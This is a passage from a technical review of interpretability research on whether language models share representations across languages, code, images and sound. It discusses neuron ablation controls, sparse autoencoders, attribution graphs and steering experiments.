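A neuron could be active in every language because it responds to meaning, but it could also respond to punctuation, token position, or word frequency, or keep the hidden state at a size that later layers can handle. To support the claim that neurons are hub units, researchers need to show that each responds to a meaning and that disabling them does more harm than disabling the same number of other, equally active neurons.

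Random neurons usually fail the second condition. If the selected neurons add vectors with an average length of 5 and the random ones add vectors with an average length of 0.1, removing the selected neurons disturbs the model much more than removing the same number of random ones. A proper control group would contain neurons from the same layers that add vectors of similar length but do not respond to the meaning in question.

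| Study | Selectivity for meaning | Random control of the same size | Control matched in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Not tested | Yes | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Only for the whole pattern of activity | Roughly, for the largest regions | No |
| *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* | Indirect, through the similarity of translations | Yes, from the same layers | No |
| Le and Li | Not tested | Yes | No |
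| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | For grammar rather than meaning | Yes | No |

None of the five studies meets both conditions for individual neurons. The results also depend on the value to which researchers set a disabled neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11. Setting it to 0 removes a large constant that later layers may depend on, whereas fixing it at its average of 10 removes only the information in its variation. If setting shared neurons to zero ruins the model but fixing them at their averages does little harm, they mainly provide a constant. Chen and colleagues, Tezuka and Inoue, and Le and Li all set neurons or their parameters to zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried both methods, and the units they selected still mattered more than random ones when fixed at their averages.

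A stricter experiment could use average precision to find neurons that detect cats in languages with different scripts, then fix each neuron's activation at its average. It could compare how much this harms the model's performance on text about cats with the harm from fixing other, equally active neurons. The same controls would be useful for neurons that researchers associate with single facts, or with both speech and text.

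### Single neurons that serve many concepts

These studies contain less evidence about whether single units are shared across concepts. The most direct measurement concerns grammar. In Gemma, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found one unit in the top 1 per cent for 52 of the 67 English phenomena, while the average expected by chance is fewer than one phenomenon per unit. No unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67. The Gemma unit might represent something that many grammatical rules have in common, but it might also respond to how unexpected a sentence is, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be less expected. Because the count covers only English, it does not show that one unit serves many phenomena in many languages.

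In studies of meaning, a list of concepts that activate the same neuron is weak evidence by itself. Suppose researchers select the top 500 of 100,000 neurons for each of 1,000 concepts. If the selections were unrelated, each neuron would still be selected for five concepts on average, and about 20 neurons would be selected for 15 or more. A neuron can also have a long list because it is what Sajjad and colleagues call polysemous, meaning that its role differs from one context to another.

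A stronger case would be a neuron that responds to cats, dogs and hamsters in both English and Chinese, but not to an unrelated subject such as tax law in either language. Researchers could test for this by comparing the list of concepts that activate a neuron in each language, with lists for equally active neurons as the baseline. Counting neurons that are active in every language does not test this, because it shows which languages activate a neuron but not which concepts do.

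## Shared features and the circuits that connect them

Individual neurons may be the wrong units to examine when looking for a hub. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron performs several seemingly unrelated functions. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over several neurons.

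Suppose a layer has only four neurons and represents each concept by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts. If neurons 1 and 2 together represent cats, 1 and 3 represent tax law, and 1 and 4 represent rain, then neuron 1 responds to three unrelated subjects and no single neuron identifies cats. Ranking neurons one at a time would miss the cat pair because, if all six concepts are equally common, only a third of the texts that activate neuron 1 are about cats. Neuron 1 would also look like a unit shared across concepts, and across languages too if the model used the same pairs for French. The arrangement works only when few concepts occur at once. Cats and the concept for neurons 3 and 4 would together activate all four neurons, but so would tax law and the concept for neurons 2 and 4, so the layer's activity could not distinguish the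 two combinations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the six concepts from the four numbers. Its encoder turns a state x into a longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with length 1. In the standard version, training minimises

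‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. In the example, the state for cats is (1, 1, 0, 0). Two features that each copy one neuron could rebuild it with activations of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. A single feature pointing along neurons 1 and 2 together needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, so the activity penalty is lower with one feature for cats than with two features that copy neurons.

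Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts its features should represent. They work out what a feature represents afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

### From features to an attribution graph

An autoencoder describes a state but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure but a different target: it reads the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The activations at layer ℓ and the reconstructed output of its feed-forward layer are

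a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The training loss again combines reconstruction and sparsity:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ).

Here y^ℓ is the true output, ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the overall length of everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

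Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Replacing all the feed-forward layers with transcoders is a severe test of them. On passages where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, the model with replaced layers chose the same token half the time.

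For a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as error nodes, and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run. They do the same with the factors that normalise the hidden states. The model built this way gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and features now affect one another linearly. A feature s with activation a_s and weight w_{s→t} contributes a_s w_{s→t} to feature t, which receives in total

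h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}.

The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error nodes. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph.

Such a graph can combine a meaning with a language. Suppose a feature for largeness has activation 4 and connects with weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the French word "grand", and a feature for French text has activation 3 and connects to the same "grand" feature with weight 1. The "grand" feature then receives 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5. If its threshold is 4, the two inputs together activate it, but neither would be enough alone.

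Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since two systems can give the same answer by different steps.

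Researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this prompt has features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some agreement with the graph is trivial because the procedure holds the layers before a chosen point at fixed values, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

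The graphs show what information attention moves between positions, but not why attention moves it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to also explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. The prompts were "The opposite of 'small' is", "Le contraire de 'petit' est" and the Chinese equivalent, each followed by an opening quotation mark, and the model answered "big", "grand" and 大. All three graphs contained the same features for smallness, for the relation between opposites, and for largeness. Other features were specific to one language. Some detected the language of the text, and others, near the output, promoted the word for "large" in that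 language.

An experimenter can thus try to change three parts of the computation separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language. To change the operation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites at the final token and activated features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To change the word, they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model answered "cold" in the language of each prompt. To change the language, they swapped the features that detect it, and the model gave an answer with the same meaning in the new language.

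The inserted features came from English prompts, yet the French and Chinese prompts still produced French and Chinese answers. The later layers must have combined the inserted meaning with language information that was already there, so the features can't have worked simply by adding an English word, as a steering vector might. Feucht and colleagues separated meaning from language too, by patching attention heads in Llama 2.

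English still has a special role, because the shared features for largeness have stronger direct connections to the English output word, while other languages depend more on features that promote a word in a particular language. Features for English quotation marks also suppress features that would otherwise hold back the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shared features are truly multilingual but that English is the default output. This is close to Wendler and colleagues' concept space that leans towards English, but it attributes the lean to the connections to the output rather than to the meaning itself. It would also explain why the logit lens produces English words in the middle layers, since the lens applies the output vocabulary directly and skips the features that select another language.

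Three prompts are too few to show how common sharing is, so Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs on many subjects and their translations through the model and recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each one. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 1,000 features and 500 are the same, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 33 per cent. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller 18-layer model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

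The case is limited evidence about language models in general. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. "Small" is also a common word with an obvious opposite in all three languages. The swaps show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compute an answer through shared features, but they don't show that it does so for concepts that languages divide up differently.

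Two languages can use the same circuit without sharing units. *The Same but Different* reports that English and Chinese use the same circuit when both require the same grammatical process, even in two models trained separately, one on each language. Separate models have no neurons or features in common, so similar tasks alone can lead to similar circuits. The swaps by Lindsey and colleagues are stronger evidence of sharing because they moved features from an English run into a French or Chinese one.

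### Features for number, gender and tense

To look for shared features in grammar, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the English-dominant Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*). They also trained classifiers to recognise grammatical number, gender or tense from the hidden states, and identified the features those classifiers relied on. Many of these features were the same for languages with very different grammars.

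When the researchers ablated only the features that many languages shared, the classifiers' accuracy fell to near chance in all the languages. The information about, say, plural nouns was therefore mostly in the shared features, and the language-specific ones held too little for the classifiers to use. Because the classifiers aren't part of the model, this result doesn't show whether the model uses this information. The researchers tested that by changing the shared features during translation, which changed the grammar of the model's output in a targeted way, for example from singular to plural.

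This result agrees with the transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found using single directions. It seems to conflict with the localizer study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, in which English and Chinese shared hardly any agreement units, but the two are compatible. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared single coordinates of the hidden state, and a shared direction need not line up with any coordinate. Chinese also lacks English's subject-verb agreement, so there was less to share.

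### How a dictionary can create or hide sharing

An autoencoder or transcoder learns a set of features called its dictionary. Researchers choose the number of features, and this affects how much sharing they find. A small dictionary may have a single pet feature that covers both cats and dogs. That feature would look like a unit shared across concepts even if the model represents the two animals separately. In a larger dictionary, it may split into one feature for cats and another for dogs.

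Features can also split by language. Suppose the hidden state for the French word "chat" is the sum of a cat part of length 3 and a French part of length 1, at right angles. The dictionary can rebuild it from a cat feature and a French feature, with activations of 3 and 1, for a total penalty of 4. It can also use a single "cat in French" feature, whose activation and penalty are both √10, or about 3.16. Both options rebuild the state perfectly, but the single feature has the lower penalty. Under the cross-layer transcoder's tanh penalty, which nearly counts active features, the penalty would be about 2 for the two features and 1 for the single feature.

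Lack of room prevents this in practice. A thousand concepts in ten languages need 1,010 features if the dictionary represents concepts and languages separately, and 10,000 if it has a feature for each combination. A larger dictionary can therefore replace shared features with language-specific ones even though the model hasn't changed, so the proportion of shared features depends partly on the dictionary. This makes Claude 3.5 Haiku's greater overlap compared with the 18-layer model more credible, because Haiku's largest dictionary was bigger than the 18-layer model's, and splitting features by language would have reduced Haiku's overlap.

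A related fault is absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature already covers them. If a feature for the word "Katze" already includes the cat direction, the general cat feature may not activate on German text at all. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the cat feature doesn't cover German.

A dictionary trained mostly on English text can also exaggerate sharing by leaving out what is specific to other languages. Much of the text used to train dictionaries is English, and training favours features that reduce the loss most often. Suppose the English state for cats is (3, 1, 0) and the French one is (3, 0, 1), where the numbers are the concept, English and French components. A dictionary trained only on English learns one feature along (3, 1, 0). On the French state, this feature has 90 per cent of its English activation, so it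 looks shared. But it fails to reproduce 19 per cent of the state's squared length, including the whole French component.

Whatever the features don't capture goes into the reconstruction error. Error nodes in an attribution graph keep the total correct, but researchers can't interpret them, and they have no incoming edges. If the processing specific to Chinese is mostly in the error, the graph will show the shared part of the circuit and omit the rest.

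### Circuits made of neurons

These faults would matter less if researchers could trace circuits without a dictionary, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can. Earlier comparisons made neurons look unsuitable partly because they used the feed-forward layer's output after its projection back to the residual stream, where each coordinate is a mixture of neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about a hundred times smaller for the same quality.

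The main test was choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in English. Let m be the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong form. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model, C is the model with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average, and ∅ is the model with all neurons fixed at their averages. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the fully fixed model 0, faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of nearly half a million neurons reached almost perfect faithfulness. Fixing those neurons instead removed almost all of the model's preference for the right form. With an improved way of estimating each unit's effect, neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

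A small circuit doesn't refute superposition, because its neurons can do other things on other tasks. In the four-neuron example, a task that involves only cats and tax law needs just neurons 1, 2 and 3, however many other concepts those neurons serve. One neuron in the verb circuit is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs", and to a Russian plural adjective, which makes it a plausible hub unit for a grammatical property.

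Arora and colleagues then repeated the question about opposites in Llama 3.1 8B with six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages, making 54 prompts. They measured each neuron's attribution, which is an estimate of its effect on the answer. For each neuron, they then computed the probability that its attribution was higher on a random prompt from one group than on a random prompt from outside it. A value of 1 means that the neuron's attribution perfectly separates the group from the other prompts. The table gives some of the results, with attribution as an average percentage.

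| Neuron | Group of prompts | Separation | Attribution in the group | Attribution elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, no. 738 | "Slow" | 1.000 | 1.65 | 0.00 |
| Layer 14, no. 2801 | Size | 1.000 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Layer 14, no. 13885 | Temperature | 1.000 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Layer 16, no. 1694 | "Hot" | 1.000 | 1.66 | 0.00 |
| Layer 16, no. 8263 | Speed | 0.972 | 1.13 | 0.00 |
| Layer 31, no. 742 | Hindi | 1.000 | 24.13 | 0.00 |

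A separation of 1 for "hot" means that all nine prompts about that word, including those in Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, ranked above the other 45. A neuron with random attributions would achieve this about once in five billion times, so chance can't explain it, even in a search of half a million neurons. Shared spelling can't explain it either. The study found hundreds of neurons that strongly separated languages and tens that separated words or properties such as temperature. Language neurons appeared at all depths but were most common in the final layers. Word neurons appeared in the early and middle layers, and property neurons only in the middle layers.

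The temperature neuron is close to being a unit shared by several related concepts across many languages, because it mattered for both "hot" and "cold" but not for size or speed. However, "cold" is the answer when the question is about "hot", and vice versa, so a neuron that represented only heat could matter for both prompts. Neurons that seem to represent a single word are ambiguous in the same way. A neuron in layer 26 separates prompts about "cold" from the others almost perfectly, but its automatic description mentions high temperatures, so it probably promotes the answer "hot". Tests with statements such as "the soup is cold" could distinguish neurons that represent the word in the question from neurons that promote the answer.

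Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons from their circuits because these neurons were active in every dataset and at many positions. A simple count of units shared between languages would have ranked them near the top. The study found no single neuron that represented the relation between opposites or controlled the output language. Both seem to depend on many neurons together. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a 2026 study of models that accidentally switch language mid-answer, likewise identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, alongside a separate process that represents meaning.

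The neuron for "hot" is a good candidate for a hub unit, but attribution only estimates a neuron's effect. Confirming this requires ablating the neuron and comparing the result with that of ablating an equally active one.

### Sharing between English and Mandarin depends on training

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both assume that a feature is a straight direction. *Beyond Linear Concepts* drops this assumption and looks for clusters of hidden states, which can have any shape. The researchers took 100,000 token states at each layer, compressed them to 50 dimensions, and grouped them wherever they lay densely together. They found the clusters in a mixture of English and Mandarin text, then measured how 5,000 translated sentence pairs were distributed over them. If p_c is the share of a sentence's activity in cluster c, the shared mass of a pair is

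Σ_c min(p_c^English, p_c^Mandarin).

With shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in English and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in Mandarin, the shared mass is the sum of the smaller share at each position, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. The baseline is the average over 200 shuffles of the Mandarin sentences. Values in the table are averages over all layers, except in the last column.

| Model | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference | Layer with the largest difference |
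|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.0009 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.0242 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.0487 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.0430 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.0392 | 10 |

The study concludes that sharing between such distant languages isn't universal and depends on training. The GPT-2 result mainly confirms that models don't form shared representations for a language they haven't learned. The comparison between Llama and Qwen is more informative, because both handle Chinese and the 8B versions are similar in size, yet the difference was almost twice as large in Qwen. The two families differ in tokeniser and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which aspect of training matters. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) directly varies the mix of languages in the training data.

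Two results conflict with the findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Within the Qwen family, sharing did not grow with model size, as the difference was 25 per cent of the shuffled baseline in the smallest model and 16 per cent in the largest. The largest differences were also in the early layers rather than the middle ones. Among the labelled clusters, those for shared meaning also contributed most in the early layers, although much of the difference came from unlabelled clusters.

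The clustering method may explain part of the conflict. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a concept part of length 2 and a language part of length 3, and that different parts are at right angles to each other. The English and Mandarin states for "cat" are then √(3² + 3²), or 4.2, apart, while the English states for "cat" and "dog" are √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, apart. A method that groups nearby states will put English animals in one cluster and Mandarin animals in another, even though the concept parts are identical in the two languages. A feature pointing along the cat part would respond equally to both "cat" states. Low shared mass is therefore stronger evidence against clusters common to both languages than against a shared direction for the concept.

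The clusters also left out over half of all tokens in a typical case, and the proportion left out was highest in the later layers. Meanings that are rare in Wikipedia, or that the model represents less densely, may never form a cluster of the required 50 tokens. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that training affects sharing than it does about the depth at which sharing peaks.

### A global workspace and a semantic hub

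A shared feature could serve one purpose, such as translation, or be available to almost everything the model does. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as an account of consciousness, concerns this wider availability. In the theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace that all of them can use. A person can report what is in the workspace. The counterpart in a language model would be a limited set of representations that many later computations use and that the model can put into words.

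A workspace and a semantic hub overlap, since later computation uses both, but neither implies the other. A model could hold the French word "chat" in a form that lets it find a rhyme, count the letters or translate the word. Many processes would use that representation, but it would be specific to French. Conversely, a model could represent cats identically in thirty languages and use the representation only to translate, which would satisfy the definition of a hub but make a poor workspace.

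The two ideas also require different experiments. To test for a hub, researchers keep the task fixed and move a representation between languages, as Lindsey and colleagues did with heat and smallness. To test for a workspace, they would keep the language fixed, replace one representation, and check whether the model's outputs on unrelated tasks all change to match. If the features for "cat" are replaced with those for "dog", the model should change its translation, its definition, its answer about what sound the animal makes and its report of which animal it is thinking about. Dumas and colleagues did a limited version of this when they used the same averaged states for translations and definitions.

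## Tests with code, arithmetic, images and sound

Nearly all the experiments so far compared human languages, and a stage that only helped with translation could explain most of their results. A semantic hub should also represent different types of data in a shared way, so a recording of a dog should produce much the same hidden state as the word "dog". Wu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic, logical formulas, Python code, images and sounds. As with Chinese text, they compared hidden states and applied the logit lens, then tried to steer the output with English words.

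### Arithmetic and logical formulas

Digits and words can express the same sum, so arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison than most other data. Wu and colleagues took additions and multiplications with results of up to two digits, wrote each one out in English, and compared every expression in digits with every expression in words. This gave 1,123 exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three", and 13,293 pairs with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". The remaining 1.25 million pairs had different values. The exact translations had highly similar representations, but this proves little, because the token vectors for "5" and "five" are already alike before the first layer. More interestingly, pairs with different numbers but the same value were also more similar than pairs with different values.

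Even that could reflect the numbers being added rather than the value of the addition. The second number always has one digit, so two additions with the same value must begin with numbers no more than eight apart. "57+3" and "fifty-four plus six" have the same value and both begin with a number in the fifties, while a random partner such as "twelve plus six" begins with a very different number. A better baseline would be "fifty-four plus seven", whose first number is just as close to 57 but whose value is different.

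The logit lens gave a weaker result for arithmetic than for Chinese. After a prompt such as "8=5+", the word "three" and the digit "3" were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the digit was more probable. The hypothesis predicts that the English word is more probable in the middle layers, as English words were when Llama 3 processed Chinese.

In the steering test, Wu and colleagues tried to make the model write 2 instead of 3 in additions like "4=1+3". They took the hidden states from English phrases that a particular number completes ("three" completes "Eight equals to five plus"), subtracted one from another, and added the difference at the plus sign. They counted a success only if the model wrote "2" and then "+1", which kept the equation correct ("4=1+2+1"). At the best steering strength, this happened in over 90 per cent of 846 additions.

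A vector from English phrases thus changed which digit the model wrote, and the model then produced a correct equation. The "+1" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could complete the equation from the "4=1+2" it had already written. The researchers steered Llama 3 at layer 25 and Llama 2 at layer 30, out of 32 layers in each model. So close to the output, a push towards "two" may produce "2" simply because the tokens have similar output vectors. The same effect in a middle layer would be better evidence for a shared stage.

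Logical formulas allow stricter control over similarity. For the sentence "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the formula lists a sale with Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme. In the earlier test with swapped names, the order of the parts could still have revealed the correct formula, so Wu and colleagues also shuffled the parts, and the result held. They did not run a steering test, because the text before a name usually allows only one role.

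### Python code

Code rarely has an exact English equivalent, so Wu and colleagues decided against pairing functions with their descriptions and relied on the lens instead. In one program, a nested loop compares the numbers in a list and skips comparing a number with itself. Just before the code for skipping, the representations in Llama 2's middle layers were closest to the word "except".

A more systematic test used 974 short Python programs. At 6,923 commas inside lists, such as the one after "2.0" in "[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]", the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next. They also gave it a higher probability than "or" and "not". However, "and" is a very common word, and the lens tends to give common words a higher probability whatever the input. A better control would have compared the probability of "and" at these commas with its probability elsewhere in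 the programs.

This objection applies less to function arguments. Python's "range" function, for example, produces a series of numbers and takes arguments named "start", "end" and "step". In "range(0, 10)", 0 is the start, though the word doesn't appear. Wu and colleagues examined the hidden state just before each of 540 arguments of various functions. In the early and middle layers it was closer to the argument's name than to what the program actually contained, and in the final layers the reverse was true. The names differ from function to function, so a fixed preference for a few words explains little of this result. But "start" and "end" also occur in code, in definitions and documentation, so the result doesn't show that the model translates code into ordinary English.

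The steering test used 159 calls with a single argument, such as "range(10)". At the opening bracket, in layer 17 of Llama 2, Wu and colleagues added the output vector for "start" and subtracted the one for "end". They expected the model to write the longer form "range(0, 10)", which does the same thing. Up to 67 per cent of the calls changed in this way as they increased the strength. The new code doesn't contain the word "start", so the model wasn't just repeating it. But "range(0," is a common way to begin such a call, and Wu and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector, so some of the changes could come from any disturbance that makes the model choose its next most likely option.

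### Other programming languages

Tests of Python in Llama 2 alone are a narrow basis for conclusions about code. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied seven programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code. The models translated programs in both directions between all 21 pairs of languages, given four short examples. The researchers took the ten most probable tokens from the lens at every layer and looked them up in an English word list and in lists of keywords for 22 programming languages.

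In an example outside the seven languages, CodeLlama translated a loop from Java into Rust, where two dots denote a range of numbers. Before the model produced the dots, the lens showed "interval", "range" and "until", none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust. Across the 21 pairs, few recognisable words had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of English words and keywords then rose sharply and at first exceeded that of the correct token. English words were the most common, followed by the keywords of all the programming languages together. Among individual languages, keywords from the output language were the most common, followed by those from C++ and C#, while those from the input language were less common.

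Kargaran and colleagues conclude that other programming languages contribute to the model's concept space alongside English. The ranking of the languages is less certain, because a longer list will contain more of the tokens that the lens happens to produce. The English list is by far the longest, and C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists among the programming languages. Many keywords, such as "if" and "return", are also English words.

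They also compared hidden states for 581 short pieces of code, each written in all seven languages. Two versions of a piece counted as aligned if they were more similar to each other than either was to any other piece. C# was the best aligned overall, though only slightly ahead of Java and the other languages related to C. Averaged over pairs of languages, the share of aligned pieces reached about 90 per cent just before the last layer. But the versions came from a website that keeps variable names the same across languages, and often the comments too. These shared names could make many versions align even if the model doesn't represent what the programs do. Alignment also rose through almost all the layers instead of peaking in the middle, as it does for human languages. Shared names would explain this, since the model has to output the same names in every language. Renaming the variables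 at random in one version would show how much the names matter.

The study used the entropy measure to select neurons for English and eleven programming languages. In Llama 3.1, disabling 400 neurons selected for one language mostly harmed that language. Disabling more neurons usually widened the gap between that language and the others, but much less for C# and Java, the two best-aligned languages. In CodeLlama, only English was clearly harmed more than the other languages when its neurons were disabled. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that training on so much code made the programming languages share most of their neurons.

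Unexpectedly, disabling English neurons here did little harm to code, although researchers have had difficulty finding English neurons that other human languages don't need. Part of the model's processing of English prose is therefore unnecessary for programs. English and code could still share a stage, because the method excludes high-entropy neurons, including those active in both.

### Images and sounds

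Vision-language models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which passes through the layers as if it were a text token. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states for 1,000 photographs and their captions in two such models, LLaVA and Chameleon, and found that matching images and captions had more similar states than mismatched ones. They found the same for 1,000 ten-second sound clips and labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, a model for audio and text. Training did not directly reward the vision models for producing similar states for an image and its caption.

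Unlike a translation, though, a caption leaves out much of the original. "A man riding a horse" omits the fence, the weather and the colour of the horse, so even a model with a perfect hub would represent the caption and the photograph somewhat differently. A positive result is also hard to interpret, since the representations may be similar just because the photographs and captions share a topic, such as horses. The experiment had no equivalent of the swapped names, such as a photograph of a dog chasing a cat paired with a caption about a cat chasing a dog.

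Images of plain colours come closer to an exact match with words. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA images that were entirely red, green, blue or black. In the middle layers, the correct colour was the word nearest to the patch's representation, out of the whole vocabulary, for up to about a fifth of the patches. The prompt asked about the colour before the image appeared, which may have made colour words in general more likely, but that can't explain why the correct one came first. In photographs, LLaVA's patches were also closer to the name of the object they showed than to the names of other objects. In Chameleon this was true in only one layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

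A model steered with the word "red" may answer "red" just by repeating it, the same problem as with the Paris vectors. Wu and colleagues therefore gave Chameleon images with two colours and changed only one colour. They replaced the states of all patches of that colour with the output vector for a new colour minus the vector for the old one. The model then had to name both the new colour and the unchanged one. At the best layer, it did so in over 80 per cent of 48 cases.

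This rules out a general push towards the new word, which would have affected both colours. It doesn't show that Chameleon normally represents a red patch as something like the word "red". The patches now contained a word, and a model that can read both words and patches could name one colour from the word and the other from the patches. Wu and colleagues reply that such a mixture is unlike anything Chameleon saw in training, since it handles only complete images of a fixed size. They also tried questions that require the model to use the colours, such as naming a country whose flag has both, but Chameleon couldn't answer them even for normal images.

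In the sound experiment, Wu and colleagues gave SALMONN 1,000 recordings of animals and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the vector for the real animal's name, such as "duck" minus "dog". As they increased the strength of this change, the probability of "yes" fell for mammals and rose for other animals. The inserted word wasn't itself the answer, so the model had to use information about ducks.

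A toy example shows why adding "duck" minus "dog" may not reveal whether a model represents barking through the word "dog". Suppose the three numbers in a state represent, in order, the word "dog", the word "duck" and a barking sound. If the model represents barking through the word, the recording produces (4, 0, 0), and adding "duck" minus "dog" at a strength of 4 gives (0, 4, 0). If it represents the sound separately, the recording produces (0, 0, 4), and the same addition gives (−4, 4, 4). The model could answer "no" in either case, because both states now contain "duck". Subtracting "dog" alone would distinguish them, since it would remove the animal from the first state but leave the sound in the second.

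Many vision and audio models, including LLaVA and SALMONN, begin as text models and later receive an encoder for the new type of data. Their layers can already use states that represent words, so the easiest way to make an image useful is to give it a similar state. Experiments on such models show that a text model can take in other data through its existing representations, but not that a model trained on text and images together from the beginning would develop a shared stage. Chameleon, an early-fusion model that processes both together from its first layer, is a better test. Steering worked in Chameleon, but its image patches hardly matched the names of objects.

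### Neurons for pictures and words

Researchers studied single neurons that respond to both pictures and words before the hub hypothesis was proposed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained to match images with text. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or as a drawing. OpenAI compares it to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

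CLIP also used these neurons to classify images. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and activating it with that string could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. But some concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected the information was spread over many neurons.

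CLIP is limited evidence about language models. It was trained to give an image and its caption similar representations, so some sharing was to be expected. The written words were also parts of pictures, so the spider neuron connects different kinds of image rather than an image and a text token.

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that joined GPT-J, a text model with 28 layers, to a vision encoder trained without text. Only the single linear layer connecting them was trained on captioned images, and GPT-J stayed unchanged. The vectors this layer passed to GPT-J were no closer to relevant words than random vectors were, so the conversion from images to words must have happened inside GPT-J.

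To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each neuron the score

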